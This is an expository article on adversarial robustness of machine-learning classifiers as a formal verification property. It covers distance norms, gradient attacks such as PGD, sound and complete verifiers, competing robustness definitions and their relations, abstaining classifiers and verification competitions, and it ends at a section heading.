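# Adversarial Robustness as a Verification Property: Formal Definitions, Limits and Metrics

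## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the local robustness property

Adversarial robustness is the capacity of a machine-learning model to keep its output when its input changes slightly, even if an adversary chose the change to cause an error. It drew wide attention from about 2014, after researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores could mislabel a picture because of a change too small for a person to notice. Testing changed pictures one by one cannot rule out such errors, because there are too many to test. If each of the 784 pixels in a small grey-scale image may move by a single grey level, the image has at least 2^784 variants, roughly 10^236. Researchers in formal verification, the part of computer science that mathematically proves or disproves properties of systems, therefore defined robustness as a statement about all the variants at once. In *Adversarial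 Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 works on proving robustness, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) call it the most discussed property in their field. Its basic form, local robustness, concerns one input at a time.

### Classifiers and margins

A classifier is a function f that gives each input one label. Usually it computes a score F_i(x) for every label i and returns the label with the highest score. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits takes an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1 and produces ten scores, one per digit. If "3" scores 6.0, "8" scores 4.5 and every other digit scores lower, the label is "3". The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, here 1.5. The label can change only if another digit's score reaches that of "3", so robustness depends on how much a small change to the image can reduce the margin.

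Most experiments in the field use one of three sets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly input to networks at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

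### How large is a change?

To say that a change is small one needs a distance. Let δ = x′ − x be the list of differences, pixel by pixel, between a changed picture x′ and the original x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sorts the attacks published up to then by three ways of measuring δ, and they remain the usual ones:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, max |δ_i|. A bound of 0.02 lets every pixel get brighter or darker by up to 2% of the full range, which looks like a faint grain over the whole picture.
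- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δ_i²). It works like a budget. On an MNIST image, a budget of 1 pays for turning one black pixel white, or for shifting all 784 pixels by 1/28, about 0.036 each.
- The ℓ0 "norm" counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, show a photograph of a green traffic light that a network labels as red after a change to one pixel.

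Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double the number of changed coordinates. All inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball of radius ε around x. For images, researchers also require pixel values to stay in the valid range.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples began before the topic became widely known. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter without making the message hard to read.

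*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, gave the problem a general mathematical form. An attacker starts with a malicious sample and looks for the version with the lowest "malicious" score within a maximum distance of the original. Biggio and colleagues searched for it by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. On MNIST, they altered a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", although it bore only a weak resemblance to a 7. Their main case was a detector of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing objects tends to corrupt a PDF, but five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector.

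Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They produced a series of altered photographs that looked unchanged, but AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled them all "ostrich".

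Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made one small network misclassify every MNIST training image, but the same network made no errors under Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, it still classified about half of the images correctly. So a classifier can perform well under random noise and still have adversarial examples very close to its test images. The errors were not specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, made adversarial images for one, and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

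### The property

Local robustness turns the absence of such examples into a formula. A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

An adversarial example is then a counterexample to this property, an x′ inside the ball with a different label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the definition in this form for an arbitrary distance d. The definition needs only a classifier and a distance, with no reference to layers, weights or gradients, so it covers decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and the PDF detector with its keyword counts as well as neural networks. Researchers have since varied nearly every part of the formula, including the set of allowed changes and the "for every" quantifier.

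The formula for local robustness has no term for the adversary. If the label is constant throughout the ball, a change within it leaves the label the same, whether the change came from an attacker's algorithm, noise or a faulty sensor. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) argues for guarantees on the grounds that they hold against every method of generating adversarial inputs, including methods not yet invented.

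The formula also does not require the classifier to be correct. As Brau and colleagues stress, a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can give the same wrong label to every input near x. In the extreme case, a program that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every input for every ε. Published results therefore normally count only test inputs that the classifier labels correctly before any perturbation.

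### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes, one can calculate the largest safe radius by hand. Suppose an input has two features and the score difference between the classes is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The classifier picks class A when g(x) is positive and class B when it is negative. At x = (1, 1), g(x) = 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the label is A with a margin of 2.

A change δ moves the score difference by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. Under the ℓ2 norm, the most harmful change of a given length points in the opposite direction to the weight vector (3, 4). That vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a change of length ε lowers the difference by at most 5ε. The margin of 2 can therefore fall to zero at ε = 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest point on the boundary between the classes is (0.76, 0.68).

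Under the ℓ∞ norm both features may move by ε at the same time. The worst choice lowers each of them by the full ε, and the difference falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The safe radius is 2/7, about 0.29, with the boundary reached at roughly (0.71, 0.71). The ℓ0 count gives a bleaker result: lowering x₂ alone from 1 to 0.5 closes the gap, so the label does not survive an arbitrary change to a single feature. One classifier at one input thus has a different radius for each norm, and a radius quoted without its norm means little. (At exactly 0.4 or 2/7 the two classes tie. Below those values the label cannot change.)

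The same arithmetic explains much of why random noise affects a classifier less than an attack of the same size. Take a linear classifier on 784 pixels whose weights all have size 0.1. If every pixel moves by 0.01 in its harmful direction, the score difference shifts by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.784. If every pixel moves by 0.01 up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √784 × 0.001 = 0.028, which is 28 times smaller. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, although many readers of the early results took them for a defect of deep networks in particular. The radius is harder to calculate for deep networks because their gradient changes from point to point, so no short formula gives it.

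### Searching for a counterexample

An attack is a search for an adversarial example, and most attacks on networks follow gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which measures how badly the classifier predicts the correct label. On the linear classifier above, that step lands exactly on the worst point of the ℓ∞ ball. On a network it often does not, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a model is. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued instead for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the picture back into the ball whenever it has left: x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t))), where L is the loss and Π is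 the move back. Running PGD several times from random starting points makes a poor result less likely. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the classifier and uses no gradients.

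Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the changed input and checking the label. If an attack fails, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the search missed it. Biggio and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in their PDF experiment. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the linear detector because their scores were almost flat in many places, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Evasion became far more successful once the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files.

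Croce and Hein showed this even more clearly on a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD had little success against it because nearly all entries of the gradient were rounded to zero. They then divided all of the classifier's scores by a constant, and PGD found many more adversarial examples. The division cannot change which score is highest, so every decision, and therefore the true robustness, stayed the same. They also ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%.

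The best opposing evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. It is therefore plausible that PGD usually comes close to the highest loss a gradient-based search can find. They acknowledge, however, that isolated points with much higher loss may exist, and no number of restarts would rule them out.

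### Proving that none exists

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the robustness formula holds. It is sound if it never claims a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", which means only that its method was too coarse to decide. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

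Ideally, a verifier is sound, complete and fast, but the problem is NP-hard for common networks, so the running time of every known sound and complete method can grow very quickly with network size. Meng and colleagues report that early tools were sound and complete but slow, while more recent ones are commonly faster and still sound, but incomplete.

*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the neural network specification language Vehicle, gives a small example of a completed proof. The specification requires that, for every valid image within ℓ∞ distance ε of a given MNIST image, the correct digit scores higher than each of the other nine. At ε = 0.005, slightly more than one grey level out of 255, the verifier Marabou proves this for both sample images. As ε grows, fewer images satisfy the property.

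Proofs thus give lower bounds on the true radius, and attacks give upper bounds. In the linear example the ℓ2 radius is 0.4. A crude verifier might replace the ℓ2 ball with the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, which contains it. This verifier is sound, but it can prove robustness only up to 0.29, so for ε = 0.35 it returns "unknown" although the classifier is robust. A crude attack might change only the first feature. It needs a change of 2/3, about 0.67, so at ε = 0.5 it fails although adversarial examples exist. With only these two tools, we would know that the radius lies between 0.29 and 0.67.

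For a whole test set, the bounds can be expressed as percentages. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. At a fixed ε, an attack finds adversarial examples for 250 of those images, and a sound verifier proves robustness for 550. The attack fails on the other 700 correctly classified images, so the empirical robust accuracy is 70%, an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The certified accuracy is 55%, a lower bound. The remaining 150 images have neither a counterexample nor a proof, and only a stronger attack or a more precise verifier can determine whether the network is robust on them.

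## Formal statements of robustness and how they differ

Local robustness requires a classifier to give the same label to every point in a ball around an input. Other definitions limit how much the scores may change, or compare each answer with the correct one. A classifier can satisfy one definition and violate another at the same input. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya et al., 2021) traces four such definitions to four ways of training networks. Each training method optimizes for its own version of robustness, often implicitly.

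### Four definitions

Here x is an input with correct label y, F(x) is the list of scores, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. Each condition below must hold for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

- Classification robustness, CR(ε), requires f(x′) = y. Engineers aim at it when they add noisy or rotated copies of the training images to the training set, a method known as data augmentation.
- Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η), requires P_y(x′) > η, where P_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It comes from work on training with logical constraints.
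- Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ), requires ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ, so the scores may move by at most δ. Casadio and colleagues associate it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst perturbed inputs that an attack can find.
- Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L), requires ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′). Here the permitted movement of the scores shrinks as x′ gets closer to x.

CR is slightly stronger than the local robustness of the previous section, because it also requires f to classify x correctly. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives a formula for each case. The first fixes a label j in advance, as CR does with the correct label, and requires it throughout the ball. The second requires only that some label j apply throughout the ball. Since x lies in its own ball, that label can only be f(x), so the second formula is equivalent to local robustness.

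SCR exists because gradient-based training needs a penalty that changes gradually as the weights change, but the top-scoring label changes abruptly. DL2, a method for turning logical formulas into training penalties, therefore replaced "the correct label has the highest score" with "the correct label has a probability above 0.52".

### Which definition implies which

LR implies SR. If LR(ε, L) holds, the scores change by at most L · d(x, x′). Inside the ball this is at most Lε, so SR(ε, Lε) holds. For example, with ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the scores change by at most 1.

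The converse fails because SR does not restrict where in the ball the scores change. Suppose a score rises by 0.5 within a distance of 0.001 from x and then stays flat. SR(0.1, 1) holds, but the slope near x is 500, so LR(0.1, 10) does not. Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy SR but violate LR for every L. This requires an infinitely steep function, such as one that grows like the square root of the distance from x. Brau and colleagues point out that a feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention always has a finite L. For such networks the difficulty is that L may be enormous.

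SCR implies CR whenever η is above 0.5, because two labels cannot both have more than half of the probability. With η = 0.4, SCR no longer implies CR, because "7" satisfies SCR with probability 0.42 even if the classifier predicts "9" with probability 0.45. CR does not imply SCR either, because with ten possible digits the classifier can predict "7" with a probability of 0.3 as long as every other digit has less.

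Neither SR nor CR implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with a badly written 7, which a network labels "7" with a probability of only 51%. With an SR tolerance of 10 percentage points, a small perturbation that lowers the probability to 49% and flips the label to "9" satisfies SR's condition but violates CR's. Another perturbation raises the probability to 91%, which keeps the label but moves the output by 40 points, so it satisfies CR's condition but violates SR's. The conflict arises only near a boundary between labels. For a clear 7 at 85%, a drop to 83% satisfies both conditions, and a drop to 45% that changes the label to "9" violates both.

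Casadio and colleagues think that CR gives the wrong verdict in both of the 51% cases. Whether it does depends on how the output is used. If a machine sorts letters by the label alone, the small drop to 49% sends a letter to the wrong town and the jump to 91% does no harm. But if the machine passes doubtful digits to a clerk, the jump to 91% is the more serious fault, because it hides a justified doubt about the digit.

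A large enough margin restores the link between SR and a constant label. If no single score moves by more than δ, the margin shrinks by at most 2δ, so the label cannot change when the margin exceeds 2δ. The digit network of the previous section gave "3" a score of 6.0 and "8" a score of 4.5, a margin of 1.5. SR with δ = 0.7 guarantees the label there, whereas SR with δ = 0.8 does not. (The same reasoning turns a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant into a certificate.)

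### An early experiment with the four definitions

Casadio and colleagues also measured how often small networks satisfy these properties. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format, and ten classes of German traffic signs from the GTSRB collection, converted to 48-by-48-pixel greyscale images. The networks had two layers, and in most tests the first had 100 neurons. For the proofs, the researchers cut it to 30 to make verification with Marabou easier.

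The researchers trained four networks on each dataset. One had ordinary training, and the other three had an added penalty for violations of SCR, SR or LR that PGD found near the training images. Marabou then checked 200 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, with δ = 10 and L = 10. No network satisfied LR on any image. The table gives the percentage of images on which each network satisfied CR and SR, with Fashion-MNIST before the slash and GTSRB after it.

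| Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for SCR | Trained for SR | Trained for LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| SR | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Ordinary training gave good accuracy (88% on clothing and 92% on signs, for the 100-neuron versions) but almost no robustness. Random testing would not have revealed this lack of robustness, because 100% of the points the researchers drew at random from the balls satisfied SR and more than 98% satisfied SCR.

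The complete failure on LR is less serious than it looks because the LR check was at least ten times stricter than the SR check. At a radius of 0.1, L = 10 lets the scores move by at most 1, while the SR check allowed them to move by 10. A larger L might have given a different result. The large δ also explains why the LR-trained clothing network satisfied SR on every image but CR on only 34%, because with δ = 10, SR guarantees a constant label only where the margin exceeds 20.

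Casadio and colleagues concluded that training for a stronger property makes a weaker one easier to verify. The SR results support this, but the CR results give it little support. Training for SCR, which implies CR, raised the CR figures by only half a percentage point, while training for LR, which does not imply CR, raised them far more.

Lipschitz robustness was still awkward to verify several years later. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, trained a small controller with a penalty on steep slopes and tried to prove LR with Marabou. They could not encode the input distance in the formula, so they tested a form of SR instead. At a radius of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, they proved this property at 23.9% of the training points, compared with 17.0% for a controller trained without the penalty.

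### What counts as an error

CR and SCR compare the perturbed answer with the correct label of x, while SR and LR compare it with the network's own output at x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found the same divergence across the literature on adversarial examples. Let c be the function that gives every input its true label. A perturbed input x′ may then count as an error in three ways:

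- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the prediction has changed.
- f(x′) ≠ c(x): the prediction differs from the true label at the centre of the ball. Diochnos and colleagues call x′ a corrupted instance, since the classifier's task is to recover the label of the original.
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the prediction differs from the true label at the perturbed point itself, so x′ lies in what they call the error region.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness "constant-in-the-ball" when errors are defined relative to c(x) and "exact-in-the-ball" when they are defined relative to c(x′).

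All three conditions are equivalent if the classifier is right at x and the true label is the same throughout the ball. Both assumptions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph and an imperceptible change, so many experiments do not need to choose between the conditions. The choice matters when the true label can change within the ball.

Suppose a machine is safe below 100 degrees and too hot from 100 upwards. Take a reading of 98 and ε = 3, so the ball runs from 95 to 101. A perfect classifier switches from "safe" to "hot" at 100, which is inside the ball. Although it never makes a mistake, it counts as non-robust if robustness requires a constant prediction throughout the ball, or if it requires every prediction there to match the true label at 98. A faulty classifier that switches at 104 meets both requirements because it answers "safe" throughout the ball, but it is wrong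 for every reading from 100 to 101. We find these errors only if we compare each prediction with c(x′), the true label of the perturbed reading x′.

In an extreme case from Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label of a string of bits is "odd" or "even", according to the number of ones in it. Flipping any bit changes the true label, so when an adversary can flip one bit, a classifier that is always correct has a constant-in-the-ball error rate of 100% but an exact-in-the-ball error rate of zero.

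The choice of definition can also make a classifier look much more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. For a learned rule with k features on its list, an attacker must change k/2 + 2^(−k) features on average to change the prediction. If the learned rule lists 20 features and the true rule lists 2, the average is about 10 changes. By the c(x′) standard, however, their upper bound is 3 changes. The attacker can usually switch on the two features in the true rule, which makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no" because other features on its list are missing.

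Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both prefer the comparison with c(x′), because only this one guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. However, it requires knowing the true label at points that nobody has labelled, while the other comparisons need at most the label of x, which a test set supplies. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that exact-in-the-ball robustness has been studied much less than constant-in-the-ball robustness.

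<br>

Learning also becomes harder under the exact standard. Suppose two features always agree in the training data and the true label depends on only one of them. A learner cannot tell which one, but this does not matter as long as the features keep agreeing. An attacker who flips one of them creates an input on which the two candidate rules disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues show that any learner has a robust error rate of at least one half for at least one of the two possible true rules. They extend the argument to every nontrivial class of rules, showing that no learner can guarantee exact-in-the-ball robustness to a single flipped bit for all data distributions from a reasonable number of examples.

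Diochnos and colleagues prove another limit for inputs made of n uniformly random bits. For any classifier that errs on 1% of these inputs, an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits per input, or 117 bits out of 10,000. They acknowledge that images and speech do not resemble random bits, so the number does not apply to practical classifiers.

Casadio and colleagues prefer the network's own output as the standard, at least in training, because a penalty based on the true label also applies to a network that is stable but wrong at x. Such a penalty mixes accuracy with robustness, so an engineer cannot weigh the two goals separately.

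### Stability without correctness

A certificate applies only to the changed-prediction standard, so it does not guarantee that the predicted label is correct. The linear classifier of the previous section, with score difference 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, gives the input (1, 1) the label A with an ℓ2 radius of 0.4. Let A mean "harmless file" and B "malicious file", and suppose that the file at (1, 1) is in fact malicious. The radius is still 0.4, because the calculation uses only the weights and the margin, and every file within that radius also gets the label "harmless". With the same weights, a larger score difference would give a larger radius, even though the label is wrong.

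A program would need the true label at the moment of use to certify correctness, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to this. Test-set results avoid this problem at the centre of the ball because they count only images that the classifier labels correctly, so they measure constant-in-the-ball robustness. Correctness elsewhere in the ball still depends on the assumption that a small change to the image does not change its true label.

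### System, environment and specification

Formal verification usually describes a problem in three parts: a system S, an environment E in which it runs and a specification φ that it should satisfy. The notation S ∥ E ⊨ φ means that S, operating in E, satisfies φ. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, put adversarial robustness in this form. The classifier is the system, the attacker is the environment and robustness is the specification. The classifier fails at x if there is an input x* that meets three constraints:

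- Admissibility: x* belongs to a set X̃ of inputs that the attacker may use.
- Distance: D(μ(x, x*), α) holds, where μ measures how far x* is from x and α is the limit.
- Target behaviour: A(x, x*, β) holds, meaning that the classifier's behaviour has changed in the way the attacker wants, by at least β.

For local robustness on images, X̃ contains the lists of valid pixel values, the distance constraint is ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, and the target behaviour is f(x*) ≠ f(x). The classifier is robust at x if no x* meets all three constraints. Replacing the target behaviour with ‖F(x*) − F(x)‖ > δ gives SR. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, the target behaviour is f(x*) = t. The PDF attack in the previous section, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, differs from an attack on images mainly in X̃.

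Dreossi and colleagues recast several published attacks in this way. A 2013 attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, so it fixes the target behaviour and minimises α. PGD fixes α and maximises the loss, which serves as β. Another attack looks for images that stay adversarial when photographed from different angles, so it averages both the distance and the target over a set of transformations.

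The framework makes it easier to see which part of a definition people disagree about. A critic who thinks pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity objects to μ, and one who wants to allow rotations objects to X̃ or μ. A disagreement about which true label to use concerns A. The framework doesn't determine which choice is right, and a verifier can prove a badly chosen specification as readily as a good one. The framework also counts a single bad input as failure, whereas probabilistic definitions tolerate a small share of bad inputs.

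### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

All of these statements concern one input x. On a connected input space, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be locally robust everywhere.

To see why, take an input a with label A and an input b with label B. In a connected space, one can get from a to b in steps no longer than ε, however small ε is. The label starts as A and ends as B, so at least one step must join two inputs with different labels. Those inputs are within ε of each other, so the classifier is not ε-robust at either of them.

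On MNIST-sized images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ten ℓ∞ steps of 0.1 can always blend a "3" into an "8". At least one of those steps changes the label of any classifier that tells the two images apart. This is hardly a defect, since a person would also hesitate somewhere along the way. A label change is still unavoidable when images have discrete grey levels, as long as the step size ε is at least one level.

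SR and LR avoid this problem because they limit how much the scores can change but allow the label to change. The linear score difference above has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 5 at every input, even though the label switches where the difference crosses zero. Casadio and colleagues therefore list SR and LR, but not CR and SCR, as globally desirable.

Local robustness at selected inputs remains possible if inputs with different labels are far enough apart. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two ε-robust inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both inputs and would need both labels. For example, if an image of a 3 and an image of an 8 are 0.15 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at both with ε = 0.1.

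Leino and colleagues repair the global definition by letting the classifier abstain with the answer ⊥, which means "no certified label". A classifier is ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, the two answers are equal or at least one is ⊥. The classifier must then abstain on a strip at least ε wide between regions with different labels.

One can build such a classifier from any method that certifies local robustness. The classifier returns the usual label if the method proves robustness at radius ε/2, and ⊥ otherwise. If two inputs within ε of each other both receive labels rather than ⊥, those labels must match, because the inputs' midpoint lies within ε/2 of both and must share the label of each.

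For the linear classifier with ε = 0.4, the ℓ2 radius to certify is 0.2. A change of that length moves the score difference by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the classifier returns A when the difference is above 1, B when it is below −1, and ⊥ (abstains) in between. At (1, 1) the difference is 2, so the classifier returns A. At (0.8, 0.8) the difference is 0.6, so it abstains, although the original label was also A.

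A classifier that always returns ⊥ is globally robust but useless, so global robustness must be reported together with a measure of accuracy. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues' network gave correct, certified answers for 63% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, which they reported as better than any earlier method. An attacker can still use a small change to turn a label into ⊥, though not into another label, so the system needs a rule for what to do when the classifier abstains.

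### From test images to the next input

A proof of local robustness at a test image covers only the ε-ball around that image. Even with proofs for 10,000 test images, a new photograph almost never falls inside any of the balls, because it will differ from each test image by more than ε in at least one pixel.

Certified accuracy on the test set does provide an estimate for future images. In the earlier example, it was 55% on 1,000 test images. If those images were a random sample, the classifier should be both correct and provably robust on about 55% of future images from the same source, give or take three percentage points. The estimate does not identify which images these are, and it can be wrong if the source changes, for instance because a camera moves or an attacker chooses the starting images.

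A guarantee for a new input therefore requires computing a certificate when the input arrives. The abstaining classifier of Leino and colleagues does this for every input, using bounds on how fast its scores can change. Many other methods are too slow for this. According to Leino and colleagues, most verifiers available in 2021 ran for minutes or hours on moderately sized image networks before timing out, or ran out of memory. A certificate also cannot show that the new prediction is correct, because the input has no label yet.

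An engineer can avoid certifying inputs one by one if the desired behaviour can be stated as a rule for a whole region of inputs. Kessler and colleagues tried this with their drone controller, which has only six inputs. One rule required the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it was at least a distance y* above its target path. Marabou checked the rule for all inputs within the range of the training data, so a proof also covers future inputs in that range. The rule held only from y* = 46 with ordinary training, and from y* = 30 with adversarial training. Kessler and colleagues consider the resulting corridor around the path too wide to be practical. This approach does not currently work for photographs, because nobody can write down a rule for which arrays of pixels show a cat.

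## The view that proofs in a small ball are the right first target

Proving a program correct requires a specification of what it should do. Albarghouthi (2021) recalls in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small program computed factorials. The proof was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Engineers use neural networks for tasks such as recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi because nobody has such a definition for them. Many verification researchers therefore start with local robustness, which is weaker than correctness but easy to write down.

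### A specification from one labelled image

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) gave an early version of this argument. A person labels one image, because nobody can write a formula for the correct label. A user can then choose a region around that image in which every picture clearly shows the same thing, and require the classifier's label to stay constant there.

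For an ℓ∞ ball, the complete specification is short. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a case study for a space application, uses a target class and a lower and upper bound for each input value. For an MNIST image, that means one digit and 784 ranges. A script can generate this specification from any labelled image. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic-sign benchmark with 45 specifications, made from three networks, three images per network and five radii. Writing a formula for what a stop sign looks like would be far harder.

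Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, chose robustness for the same reason. They describe obtaining a specification as a key challenge in verification. Engineers can write properties by hand for each system, but robustness is desirable for every network.

Researchers can also use a precise property to compare tools. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives every verifier the same networks and specifications and runs them on hardware of equal cost. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so if one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, they ask for the counterexample and run the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

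### The record of defences without proofs

Supporters of proofs also point to defences that failed after researchers had tested them only with attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network's weights, but none proved it. Seven of the defences owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, which deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits the original papers had set for the attacker.

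One of these defences replaced each pixel value with a row of bits, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its bits unchanged, so a gradient-based attack gets no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by running the network as designed but calculating the gradient through a smooth approximation of the encoding. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for a network that had adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

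Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors' best attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

Testing by attack did not always mislead, since Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for two of the nine methods (the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it). However, they point out that one successful attack is enough to defeat a defense, so a defender must show that none exists. A sound proof shows this for a given classifier, input, norm and radius. It does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as rotations.

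Athalye and colleagues show how often robustness claims based on attacks failed. Their study does not compare certified with uncertified defences, because they excluded two papers with provable guarantees. The advantage of a proof follows from the definition of soundness and depends on the verifier having no errors.

### The same tools on other properties

Another argument for starting with small balls is that verifiers built for robustness can check many other properties. A verifier takes a network, a condition Φ on its inputs and a condition Ψ on its outputs, and tries to prove that every input satisfying Φ produces an output satisfying Ψ. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses this general form and gives local robustness as an example, where Φ describes the ball and Ψ requires the original label to score highest. The same program can check other properties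 when Φ and Ψ are changed.

The 2025 competition included 25 benchmarks, of which the organisers' overview lists only five under image classification. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran on all 25. Two of them show how far the properties now range:

- One benchmark concerns the stability of a neural network that steers a quadrotor drone. It uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should fall as the drone returns to its resting state. If the verifier proves that the quantity falls throughout a suitable region, the controller will bring the drone back from any state in that region. A second neural network stands in for the drone's physics, so the proof is only as good as that approximation.
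- Another concerns a network that predicts how to run a power grid for a given demand. The verifier varies the demand around a known case and checks whether the prediction stays within tolerance on power balance, line capacity, generator output and voltage. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

These examples support the claim that the tools are general, but they do not show that robustness had to come first. Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou, checked rules for aircraft in its first paper, alongside a small set of robustness tests.

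### A rule for avoiding collisions

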